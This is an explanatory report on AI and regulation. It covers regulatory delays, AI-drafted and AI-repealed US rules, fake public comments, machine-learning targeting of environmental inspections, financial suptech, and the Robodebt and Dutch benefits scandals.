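| New chemical in the US, since 2016 | The company has to wait |
| Chemical already on the US market | Sales continue |
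| New drug under a law that bans drugs by name | Sales are legal |
| DNA order where screening is voluntary | The supplier chooses whether to check |

EPA is slow to act on existing chemicals as well as new ones. Delays in reviewing a new chemical keep a possible hazard off the market, though they may also hold back a safer substitute for something already in use, while delays in regulating an existing chemical leave people exposed. EPA finished its risk evaluation of the solvent 1-bromopropane in August 2020 and found an unreasonable risk. The law gave it two years to issue a final rule, but in its 2026 agenda the agency predicted one for August 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond. EPA has also postponed its proposed rule on older uses of asbestos from December 2025 to June 2027.

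If AI produced a wave of new industrial chemicals, the American backlog would grow, but the chemicals would mostly stay off the market. A wave of new street drugs or unscreened DNA orders would reach people at once. The pacing problem is most dangerous where products are allowed unless a rule forbids them, and even a modest increase in speed from AI could matter there. Requiring approval first also has a weakness, because long delays give industry a strong argument for loosening the law. Both houses of Congress held hearings on draft changes to TSCA in early 2026.

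### Rules that keep up

Rules can also cover products that nobody has invented yet. Class bans on drugs do this, and EPA did something similar in December 2024 when it made all PFAS, a large family of very persistent chemicals, ineligible for low-volume exemptions. But rules for a broad class also cover harmless substances. Scientists objected to the US class ban on fentanyl-related substances partly because it made research on possible treatments harder.

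Other rules update automatically. When the EU classifies a chemical as a proven or presumed cause of cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm, its cosmetics law bans the chemical unless regulators grant an exemption. The EU banned TPO, an ingredient in gel nail polish, this way in September 2025, without a separate debate about nail polish. But when a classification is wrong, automatic rules repeat the error. In 2022 an EU court annulled a classification of titanium dioxide as a suspected carcinogen because experts had made an error in assessing a key study. AI could help officials keep lists of classified chemicals current, but any list that triggers automatic bans needs a quick appeals process.

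Collingridge's answer was to favour decisions that are easy to reverse. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, revisits this work in light of current concerns about responsible innovation. One way to apply his idea is to make decisions temporary. Since 2011, British ministers have been able to ban a drug they suspect is harmful for up to 12 months while experts study it. EPA's orders on new chemicals, by contrast, often let a company sell a chemical under restrictions until it supplies more data. In the 2024 fiscal year, EPA allowed 132 chemicals or new uses on such terms and 40 without restrictions.

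These orders bind only the company that applied. To set similar limits for everyone else, EPA has to write a separate rule for each chemical. Prero and colleagues found that by late 2025, 148 chemicals were waiting for a proposed rule and another 194 cases for a final one. Speeding up the initial review without also speeding up rulemaking would move the backlog to the rulemaking stage.

Approvals that expire raise the same difficulty, because the agency needs enough staff to reassess each product. If an agency approves 200 products a year for ten years each, and every company applies again, it will eventually have 200 renewals a year to review on top of new applications. EU law normally limits a pesticide ingredient's first approval to ten years, but regulators often extend approvals because the reassessment is late. They extended approval of the weedkiller glyphosate in 2022 because the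 EU's food safety agency needed more time. In 2023 they renewed it for ten years.

EPA cannot count on having them. Company fees pay for about a quarter of the new-chemicals programme, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026). The agency's authority to charge those fees was due to lapse on 30 September 2026. *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that Congress postponed its changes to the law as the midterm elections approached and extended the fees only until 11 December.

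## Writing the rules with AI

Agencies such as the EPA write most binding US regulations. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires them to follow a set process, and each step guards against a different kind of mistake.

1. Proposal: the agency publishes a draft rule with its reasons and evidence, so that people can object before it takes effect.
2. Public comment: anyone can respond, usually for 30 to 60 days. Comments give officials facts they may lack, such as what a filter costs or whom a chemical has harmed.
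3. Reasoned response: officials have to consider the comments and answer the significant ones, which makes it harder to ignore an awkward fact.
4. Final rule: the agency publishes the text and its explanation, and it must later defend the rule on those grounds.
5. Court review: people whom the rule affects can sue. Judges ask whether the agency considered the important aspects of the problem and whether its explanation fits the evidence.

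An agency must go through the same process to repeal a rule, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) explains. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the repeal of a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because officials had never considered requiring airbags alone. Agencies can skip public comment in some cases, such as emergencies. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025) reports that the Trump administration repeatedly skipped it, including when it loosened limits on showerhead water flow.

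The European Union relies more on elected politicians and less on judges than the United States does. The European Commission consults the public on major laws, usually for 12 weeks, and an internal board checks its analysis of their likely effects. The European Parliament and the member governments then amend the proposal and vote on it. The Commission summarises the comments but does not have to answer each significant point. A large number of comments therefore creates less legal work in the EU than in the United States, but someone with a good objection has less power to make officials answer it.

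### Fake comments before chatbots

People faked public comments on a huge scale before modern AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake.

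Fake comments came from both sides. Broadband companies paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. The marketing firms they hired were supposed to recruit real supporters, partly by offering prizes, but mostly made up people's consent. One firm used names that hackers had stolen. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal used a simple program to submit about 7.7 million comments under made-up names. The FCC voted 3 to 2 for repeal. Its chairman, Ajit Pai, had said that the substance of the comments mattered more than their number. There is no good evidence that the fake comments changed the result.

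Investigators could spot many of the fakes because they repeated the same text. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, tested whether a language model could avoid this repetition. Weiss adapted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write comments on Idaho's request to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A program then submitted 1,001 of them to the federal website, where they made up 55 per cent of the 1,810 comments received. People asked to tell the machine-written comments from human ones were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The experiment showed that officials would accept such comments, but it didn't test whether they would be swayed, because Weiss told the agency and withdrew the comments.

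### Comment campaigns in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent campaign targeted the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution across much of Los Angeles and its surroundings. The district had spent nearly two years on rules that would have added fees to new gas furnaces and water heaters, starting at $100 and $50. It estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote in June 2025, opponents sent more than 20,000 emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, the district usually received only a handful of comments on an item. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

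The district's staff asked a small sample of the supposed senders whether they had written the emails. Only five answered, and three of them said they knew nothing about the emails. Those three answers are worrying, but five responses are far too few to estimate how many emails were fake. It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of them. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told Canary Media that the company had not used its AI tools in this campaign.

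People inside the agency thought the emails almost certainly influenced the board. This is plausible, because two changed votes would have passed the rules, but the board was also under pressure from almost 40 local governments that opposed the rules and a federal prosecutor who had threatened to challenge them in court. In a similar case in the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments that regulators had received under their names through Speak4, another firm that advertises AI. Twenty-two state and local officials asked prosecutors to investigate both campaigns in March 2026, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the Los Angeles rules.

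Elected politicians seem more exposed to such campaigns than federal agencies, because they reasonably treat a large volume of email as a sign of what voters want. In a 2020 experiment, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a later OpenAI model, wrote the rest. The response rate was less than two percentage points lower for the GPT-3 emails. A lobbyist can therefore imitate thousands of constituents for little more than the cost of sending the emails.

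Federal officials, by contrast, have to answer the arguments in comments but do not have to count how many comments support each side. They can group 50,000 copies of a letter and respond once. A more serious threat would be comments that each make a different, plausible technical objection. If opponents used AI to write 2,000 of these, and staff needed half an hour to judge each one, reviewing them would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year for one person. The campaigns in California relied on the number of comments instead.

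### Using AI to draft and repeal rules

Agencies had used AI to sort comments for years before 2025. Since then, officials in the Trump administration have also tried to use it to write rules and to choose which ones to repeal.

In January 2026, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft safety regulations with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing, but the document it produced there seemed to lack the text of the regulation. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should be ready for White House review within 30 days of the first idea. He wanted rules that were "good enough", not perfect or even very good. A staff member said the department had already used AI to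 draft an unpublished aviation rule.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk initially led, focused on repealing rules. It planned to have an AI tool analyse roughly 200,000 federal regulations and expected to mark about 100,000 for removal, according to a Washington Post article about a July 2025 DOGE presentation, quoted in Public Citizen's *WaPo*. Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* reports that agencies were supposed to finish their own lists by 1 September, and that DOGE claimed in the presentation that each agency could do so in under four weeks.

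FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes records from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) about SweetREX, a tool that would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule. Staff would make the final decision, but deletion was "the default case" in their instructions. An official who disagreed with a deletion had to write down why, while one who agreed could leave the spreadsheet blank. This made it easier to accept the tool's mistakes than to correct them. The records do not show whether HUD changed any rule as a result, and HUD withheld over 100 related documents, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. The Department of Veterans Affairs did use AI to repeal guidance documents, according to records described in *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* by Democracy Forward, a legal group that opposes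 the administration's policies.

The claimed time savings are hard to believe. DOGE said that SweetREX would cut the time needed to make a rule by at least 90 per cent and could review more than 100,000 comments in 2.4 hours instead of 36. But 36 hours for 100,000 comments is about 1.3 seconds per comment, and a former Labor Department official told FedScoop that such reviews often took weeks. The comparison could understate how much reading time AI would save, or leave out most of the work officials do when they review comments.

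Faster drafting also shortens only part of the process. Suppose a rule takes 24 months and staff spend four of them writing. If AI cut the writing time by 90 per cent, the rule would still take more than 20 months, because officials would still have to gather evidence, wait for comments and agree on a policy. Using AI on those steps too could save more time, but mistakes there would do more damage.

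### The duty to give reasons

Some lawyers doubt that an agency can properly explain a decision if it relied on a system that nobody fully understands. In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, Jones and Ünel ask whether agencies that develop rules with AI can meet their legal duties. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours strong regulation, points out that SweetREX runs mainly on Gemini, so the government probably does not fully know how the model's developers trained it. The tool's advice might reflect factors that Congress never meant the agency to consider.

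Courts normally judge an agency's published reasons and evidence and do not investigate how its staff thought of them. An argument can still be sound if a chatbot suggested it. But the reasons have to be the agency's real ones. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because officials had contrived their explanation for it. An agency that decided to repeal a rule and then had AI produce a justification could have the same problem.

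Two court rulings in 2026 give some idea of how judges will treat AI, though both concerned grants, not regulations. In the first case, DOGE staff gave ChatGPT descriptions of humanities grants and asked whether each related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The government then cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Judge McMahon (2026) ruled against the government in May in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) explains that the court found breaches of free speech and equal protection. The court also held the government responsible for ChatGPT's classifications, since DOGE chose the tool, wrote the question and adopted the answers.

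In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia temporarily blocked new conditions on grants to prevent teenage pregnancy in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*. The judge found that the conditions were probably too vague and at odds with the evidence. The department had also cited studies that seemed not to exist or not to support its claims, which the judge called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". According to a declaration in the case, five of the seven articles could not be found as cited. The court did not establish that officials had used AI, and the false citations were one of several weaknesses.

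Even a low rate of citation errors could cause problems in a long rule. If a rule cites 300 sources and each citation has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Courts can overlook a harmless error, but a false study that supports a central claim would not count as one.

Someone therefore has to check the draft. Ascher (2026), *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, proposes asking whether checking an answer takes less work than producing it. A lawyer can quickly check whether a rule fits one court decision, but would have to redo the research to confirm that it fits every relevant decision. Ascher also wants agencies to limit their use of AI to what staff have time to review. The Department of Transportation, however, had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees,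 including more than 100 lawyers, in about a year, which leaves fewer people to review drafts.

### Better rules, or only faster ones?

Interest groups disagree about whether agencies should use AI for this work. Skerry (2026), writing for the consumer group Public Citizen, opposes any use of AI in federal rulemaking. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* favours using it to find rules that duplicate each other or go beyond what Congress authorised. The foundation supports deregulation, but it warns that courts could strike down a rule over a small AI error. The same kind of search could help an agency that wants stronger protection, for example by finding two safety rules that contradict each other. In 2020 the US health department used AI to find outdated references and typing errors in its regulations,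 and corrected them through an ordinary final rule. Staff could easily check those suggestions, but it is much harder to judge whether a law still requires a regulation.

Reading every comment would be valuable because a single one can contain the decisive fact. Some current tools seem poorly suited to finding it. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal. A count of opinions doesn't identify the arguments that the law requires officials to answer. A regional EPA office has gone further and tested AI that summarises comments and drafts replies, according to the National Law Review.

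AI could also help people who cannot afford a lobbyist. A tenants' association could use it to understand a 300-page proposal and write a comment that cites the right evidence. This would correct an imbalance. In a 2006 study of 40 US rules, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that businesses had submitted more than half of the comments. But businesses can use the same tools, and they already have the data and lawyers to make the most of them. Easier participation can also flood officials with submissions. Planning Magazine describes a British service that can automatically send one person's objection to every housing project under review.

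Ascher suggests two ways for agencies to test whether their tools work. They could have AI summarise the comments on old rules and compare the results with their own analysis, or they could check its summaries against a sample of important comments. A random sample can miss rare mistakes. If staff check 300 random comments and find no mistakes, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. With 100,000 comments, that still allows for nearly 1,000 mistakes, and one of them could involve a comment that identifies a deadly flaw. Agencies could run a harder test by hiding some important comments in a copy of the file and counting how many the tool finds.

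To test AI in drafting, an agency could randomly assign similar, low-stakes rules to teams with and without it. Outside experts could then check the drafts for legal errors, missing evidence and unanswered objections, without knowing which teams had used AI. The agency would also have to count the hours staff spent checking drafts. Court results would help, but opponents challenge only some rules, and a rule that survives in court may still protect nobody. The strongest evidence would be that, years later, rules written with AI had prevented more deaths or pollution for the same cost than comparable rules written without it. No agency has published such a comparison, so the main argument for AI in rulemaking is still speed.

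## Machine learning in inspection, supervision and enforcement

Most regulators can inspect only a small share of the sites they oversee. Under the Clean Water Act, the main US law on water pollution, EPA and the states regulate more than 300,000 facilities but can inspect less than 10 per cent of them in a year, according to Stanford News' *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring*. Inspectors have traditionally chosen sites by following a rota, responding to complaints and using their own sense of which firms cause trouble. Some agencies now use machine learning to help them choose, and they usually judge it by the hit rate, the share of inspections that find a violation.

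### How a model ranks sites

EPA's model for hazardous waste is the best-tested example. The University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab began working with the agency in 2015, and the lab's director, the economist Michael Greenstone, later explained the method to state officials (Greenstone (2018), in *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting*). Most such models follow the same sequence of steps.

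1. Data: analysts combine records on each site, such as its location, industry, past inspections and violations of other laws. The Chicago team had 15 years of records and thousands of variables.
2. Training: software looks for patterns that distinguish past inspections that found a severe violation from those that did not. One common method, a random forest, builds many decision trees and combines their answers. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the site shipped more than five tons of waste.
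3. Ranking: the model gives every site a score for how likely an inspection is to find a severe violation.
4. Visit: inspectors go to the highest-scoring sites and record what they find.
5. Retraining: analysts add the new results to the data and train the model again, so that it reflects changes in the industry.

A high risk score is only a reason to inspect a site. If inspectors find no violations, the regulator has wasted a visit and the firm has lost a day.

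### The sites nobody visited

The weakness of this method is in its first step, because a model can learn only from inspections that took place, and someone chose those sites for a reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, inspectors visit old factories only when neighbours complain of a smell, and 40 per cent of those visits find a violation. If the records do not mention the smell, the model will give every old factory a risk of 40 per cent, though the true rate among those without complaints might be 10 per cent. This problem, known as selection bias, can also hide danger, because a type of site that inspectors have never visited has no violations on record.

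Models can also learn the habits of individual inspectors. Chicago's health department built a model to decide which restaurants to inspect first, and the model grouped inspectors by how often they had cited critical violations. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019) examined a test set of 1,637 inspections. The strictest group of inspectors had made the most recent visit to 99 of the restaurants, and the model put all 99 among the first 234 on its list. Some of those restaurants may have been dirtier, but the ranking partly reflected which inspectors had visited them.

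Retraining alone does not fix this. If a model wrongly gives a site a low score, nobody inspects the site, so no new result corrects the score.

### The EPA field test

The Chicago team first tested its model on old records. It trained the model on inspections from 2000 to 2013, then compared its predictions of severe violations in 2014 with what inspectors had found. In the final version of this analysis, targeting inspections with the model would have raised the hit rate by 46 per cent. But the data represented only about 2 per cent of sites, so nobody knew whether the result would apply to the rest, and EPA's staff were not convinced.

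The team therefore proposed testing the model against EPA in choosing which large quantity generators to inspect. These sites produce at least 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month, or more than one kilogram of the most dangerous kinds. *Are Inspections Going to Waste?* (Meckel, 2019) describes a test over several years in which EPA and the model each chose half of the sites that inspectors visited. According to the abstract of *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?*, the model's choices had a hit rate 79 per cent higher than EPA's.

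People had expected the opposite, that selection bias would make the gain shrink outside the old records. One possible explanation is that the historical test could only reorder sites EPA had already thought worth inspecting, while in the field the model could also pick sites EPA had overlooked.

The figures of 46 and 79 per cent are final. The preliminary results that Greenstone presented in October 2018 give a better sense of scale because they include the hit rates. Inspectors found severe violations at 22 per cent of the sites EPA chose and 40 per cent of those the model selected. The lab's web pages still give an increase of 82 per cent, which those two rounded rates imply.

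EPA carried out about 1,190 hazardous waste inspections in the 2017 fiscal year. At a hit rate of 22 per cent, they would find about 262 severe violators, and at 40 per cent about 476, so Greenstone calculated that the model could have found 214 more. Alternatively, EPA could have found about 262 with 535 fewer inspections. These projections assume that the hit rate would stay at 40 per cent if the model filled the whole national schedule, but sites further down the list would probably have fewer violations than those at the top.

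EPA decided to extend the model nationwide, according to the lab. The agency's October 2025 AI strategy still listed enforcement targeting as a proof of concept, citing an inventory from the year before (EPA, 2025). By April 2026 the tool was in use and was the only deployed AI system the agency classed as "high-impact", according to the National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026).

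Inspectors may also ignore a model's advice. The Chicago researchers have built a second model, for the Clean Air Act, and estimate that it could almost double the rate of detection. J-PAL, a research centre that supports randomised trials of public policies, outlines their proposal in *The Robot Made Me Do It*. Inspectors would get access to the model in stages, in random order, and the researchers would survey them about whether and why they use it.

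### From finding violations to preventing harm

A higher hit rate matters most where inspectors would otherwise never reach the worst sites. For large generators of hazardous waste, EPA expects each state to visit a fifth of sites every year and all sites within five years. Where a state keeps to this schedule, a model changes only the order of visits, though it still helps to find a leaking drum in the first year instead of the fifth. Some states do not keep to it. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Trends in Resource Conservation and Recovery Act State-Level Enforcement Data* (2026) found that inspectors had visited 81 per cent of the 6,827 large generators from 2020 to 2024. The average was 65 per cent in 15 states that had EPA's permission to follow a different plan for at least part of that time.

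Inspections that find violations seldom lead to a financial penalty. Of 8,800 inspections in those years, 4,661 found at least one violation, including minor ones. Regulators took 5,156 enforcement actions, but most were informal, such as a letter or a phone call. Only 535 included a financial penalty, or about one for every nine inspections that found a violation. The median penalty was $18,750 when EPA led the inspection and $11,999 when a state did. A better list of targets gives enforcement lawyers more cases, but if the number of lawyers stays the same, the extra cases may lead only to informal action.

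The hit rate also does not measure how much harm an inspection prevents. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* estimated this by comparing workplaces that the US workplace safety regulator had randomly chosen to inspect under one programme with similar workplaces it had not. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 per cent. The paper then used machine learning to estimate where inspections would prevent the most injuries, and calculated that the regulator could have prevented more than twice as many by inspecting those workplaces. This is harder than predicting violations, because a firm may break rules that have little to do with injuries, or be so badly run that an inspection changes nothing.

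### What should the model predict?

Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks, then graduate students at Stanford University, were among the first to apply these methods to water pollution. They used past inspections to predict which facilities would fail one, and simulated different ways of allocating visits. With almost no constraints, the simulated inspections caught up to seven times as many violations as current practice. With realistic limits, such as separate budgets for each state and some chance of a visit for every facility, they caught about twice as many. The lower figure is more useful, but it still depends on the model being right about facilities that nobody had inspected. EPA's hazardous waste test checked such predictions with actual inspections.

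Benami later studied how technical choices in such a model affect who gets protection. EPA had set out to halve the rate of "significant noncompliance" with the Clean Water Act between 2019 and 2022. A facility has this status if, for example, it exceeds its limit for a conventional pollutant by 40 per cent, or for a toxic one by 20 per cent, twice within six months. It then counts as one violator however much it discharges. Among facilities with individual permits that reported nitrogen and had this status because of their discharges, a single facility accounted for 40 per cent of the total excess, measured in percentages over the limit.

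Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021), in *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance*, compared two models with the same 27 inputs. One predicted whether a facility would be in significant noncompliance. The other predicted how far it would exceed its limits, using this score:

E = Σ(pᵢ / 40) + Σ(pⱼ / 20)

Here pᵢ is the percentage by which a facility exceeds its limit for each conventional pollutant, and pⱼ is the same percentage for each toxic pollutant. Dividing pᵢ by 40 and pⱼ by 20 makes toxic exceedances count double. The team then had each model select the same number of facilities.

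| | Model predicting status | Model predicting amount |
|---|---|---|
| Selected facilities in significant noncompliance | 97% | 87% |
| Average excess over permit limits | 116% | 210% |
| Average minority share of the local population | 16.7% | 19% |
| People per square mile nearby | About 400 | Nearly 700 |

The two models agreed on only about half of the facilities. Each did better at the task it was built for, so an agency cannot choose between them on accuracy alone. An agency that wants to meet its official target should use the first, and one that wants to reduce the worst pollution should use the second. The second would send inspectors to more urban areas with slightly more minority residents. Even the second model is a rough guide to harm, because it treats a small plant and a large one the same if both are at double their limits.

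A decision that involved no machine learning also changed who was protected. EPA's initiative left out facilities with general permits, which cover many similar sites at once, because states did not yet have to send EPA those facilities' discharge reports. General permits covered 42 per cent of sewage treatment plants, often only because their state had always handled the paperwork that way. Facilities with these permits tended to be in more densely populated areas with more minority residents than the average facility in the initiative. Before agencies used computers, choices like these could go unnoticed in their routines. Officials who use a model have to write such choices down, which at least lets outsiders measure the effect.

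### Looking where inspectors have not been

Regulators can avoid some selection bias by using evidence that does not come from inspections. *Machine-learned epidemiology* (2018) describes a system called FINDER, which used anonymous data on where people had been and what they later searched for online. FINDER flagged a restaurant if an unusually large share of its visitors later searched for symptoms of food poisoning. Health departments in Las Vegas and Chicago sent inspectors who did not know whether the system had prompted the visit, so they could not inspect flagged restaurants more strictly than others. Restaurants that FINDER flagged were 3.1 times as likely to be unsafe as those the departments chose by their usual methods. FINDER prompted only 132 of almost 11,000 inspections, so it supplemented the ordinary schedule by finding a few very unsafe restaurants.

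Satellite images are another independent source of information. In Wisconsin, farms that spread manure on frozen ground risk polluting rivers when the snow melts. *Detecting Environmental Violations with Satellite Imagery in Near Real Time* (2022) presented a model that detects the spreading in satellite images, and suggested using it to decide which farms to visit. The state's environmental regulator and an advocacy group, the Environmental Law & Policy Center, then tested the system in the field. The group's volunteers and staff drove about 4,300 miles to check the sites it flagged.

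*Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection* (2025) reports that a model for detecting manure spreading in satellite images was much more efficient than people searching the images by hand, and covered far more ground than complaints from the public. An advocacy group was more enthusiastic about the model than the regulator was. The group wanted to know how much spreading went on, legal or not, so nearly every detection was useful to it. The regulator could act only on violations, and spreading might be illegal for a farm with 1,001 "animal units", a measure of herd size, but legal for one with 999. A satellite image can't show that difference.

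Complaints, the traditional source of outside information, are also biased. *Automated Call for Action* (2026) cites a national dataset from China in which inspectors could not verify about a quarter of complaints and the number of complaints varied with local income and internet access. A model trained on complaints would send inspectors where people complain, which may not be where pollution is worst. The paper's system uses complaints only as background. A language model compares each pollution event with the facility's permit and cites the condition the event may have breached. That could help with the problem in Wisconsin, where the hard part was deciding whether an event was illegal.

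### Supervising banks

Financial regulators have fewer places to visit but far more data to read. They call the software that helps them oversee firms suptech, short for supervisory technology. The Monetary Authority of Singapore coined the term in 2017, and it now covers tools for spotting suspicious trades, checking firms' reports and detecting signs of money laundering. Many of these tools use machine learning.

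Surveys give very different impressions of how far AI has spread in these agencies, mostly because they ask different questions.

- The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 130 central banks and financial regulators. Only 20 per cent described their use of AI as advanced, against 40 per cent of financial firms, and 48 per cent were still exploring AI or not using it at all.
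- Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* found that about three quarters of supervisors used AI in 2026, up from 24.2 per cent the year before. Only 35 institutions answered, so each one moves the result by almost three points, and a change in who replied could explain some of the rise. The most common use was summarising documents.
- Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues (2025), in *Making suptech work*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, used a survey from 2024. Of 76 authorities that answered questions about AI, 6.6 per cent had fully deployed an AI tool for supervision. That is five authorities. Including early experiments raised the share to 41 per cent.

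These results are consistent with each other if many supervisors now summarise reports with a chatbot but few rely on AI to detect misconduct. In the Cambridge survey, 31 per cent of regulators were testing or using AI to watch markets for misconduct, and 27 per cent were testing or using it to supervise firms' controls on money laundering.

Organisation seems to matter more than money or software. Gambacorta and colleagues found that authorities with formal strategies for digital change, data and suptech used about 20 more applications than those without, and that a dedicated suptech unit was the most important factor in how many tools an authority used. Authorities that used public cloud services were also more likely to have AI tools. But the survey covers a single point in time. An authority already keen on technology may set up a unit because it has tools to run, or state capacity could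 explain both the unit and the tools.

Regulators also know little about how firms use AI. Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* reports that 24 per cent of the authorities in the Cambridge survey collected data on this, and that 43 per cent had no plans to start within two years. A supervisor who doesn't know which banks let AI approve loans cannot easily tell whether the AI is treating borrowers unlawfully.

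The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has gone further than most regulators. In April 2024 it described tools that search the web and social media for likely scams and sort them for staff to review. It also uses synthetic data to test whether firms' software would catch customers who are under sanctions. These tests avoid selection bias because the FCA knows the right answers in advance and can give every firm the same test. In 2025 it began letting firms try out AI under its supervision, which lets its staff see how the systems behave before customers depend on them.

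None of the three surveys measures whether suptech catches more wrongdoing, and 63 per cent of regulators in the Cambridge survey said the value of AI was hard to measure. Finance has no equivalent of EPA's field test. One reason is that a fraud may go undiscovered for years, whereas an inspector can see a leaking drum the same day.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The worst known failures of automated enforcement harmed people who received benefits, and machine learning contributed less to those failures than is commonly thought.

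Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple division for its central calculation and involved no machine learning. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures. The scheme divided annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year. If they had truthfully reported no income while unemployed, the scheme treated them as having been overpaid.

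Officials had previously checked such mismatches by hand, including by asking employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove that the debt was wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The department's interventions rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way might be unlawful, and in 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. By then it had claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023.

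From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model trained on past cases to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The officials did not know why the model had flagged an application, so they could not tell whether the reasons were sound. In 2020 the country's data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

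The model only chose whom to examine, and much of the damage came from later decisions by officials and courts. Officials interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, and the highest administrative court upheld this reading until 2019. Fraud teams also picked targets without the model. In one case they stopped payments to about 300 families because they suspected a childminding agency. More than 25,000 parents were wrongly treated as fraudsters or forced into ruinous repayments, and the government resigned over this in January 2021.

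In EPA's field test, the model had a hit rate of 40 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the alternative. That was excellent for deciding which factories to visit, but if EPA had fined every site on the list without visiting, it would have wrongly accused 60 per cent of them of a severe violation. Robodebt in effect skipped this kind of check. The Dutch authorities still examined cases but imposed enormous penalties for minor errors. Benefit claimants were also much less able to challenge decisions than a chemical company with lawyers, so the mistakes went on for years.

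### Firms that learn to avoid inspection

Companies also adapt to enforcement. Hino warned that they could game a model by manipulating the data they report or by relaxing their standards once they know their score is low.

Missing reports are a particular danger where firms monitor themselves. Under the Clean Water Act, facilities test their own discharges and submit the results, and about 10,100 of the 37,800 facilities with general permits failed to submit reports properly in the 2018 fiscal year. Failing to report is itself a violation, but a model that predicts only excess discharges could wrongly classify a facility that doesn't report as within its discharge limits.

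Even public bodies may measure less when they expect bad results. *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* examined more than 1,300 American air pollution monitors, many of them run by local governments, which can face stricter rules if pollution is too high. At a monitor in Jersey City, sampling fell by a third on days when the county expected bad air. The paper also found clusters of monitors with a similar pattern in at least 14 metropolitan areas. A model trained on such readings would underestimate pollution.

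Firms can also learn an inspector's timetable. In Chile, the economists Andres Gonzalez-Lira and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak ran a randomised trial of enforcement against vendors who sold hake during a seasonal ban on the fish, and used mystery shoppers to check what the vendors did. Predictable enforcement visits worked less well than unpredictable ones. Very frequent visits also worked less well, because they gave vendors more chances to learn how to get around the rules.

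AI could make this sort of learning easier. EPA publishes its inspection and enforcement records online, so a company or its consultants could train a model on the same data and estimate the company's chance of being inspected. EPA could keep its model secret, but then outsiders could not check it for the kind of bias that Benami and colleagues found.

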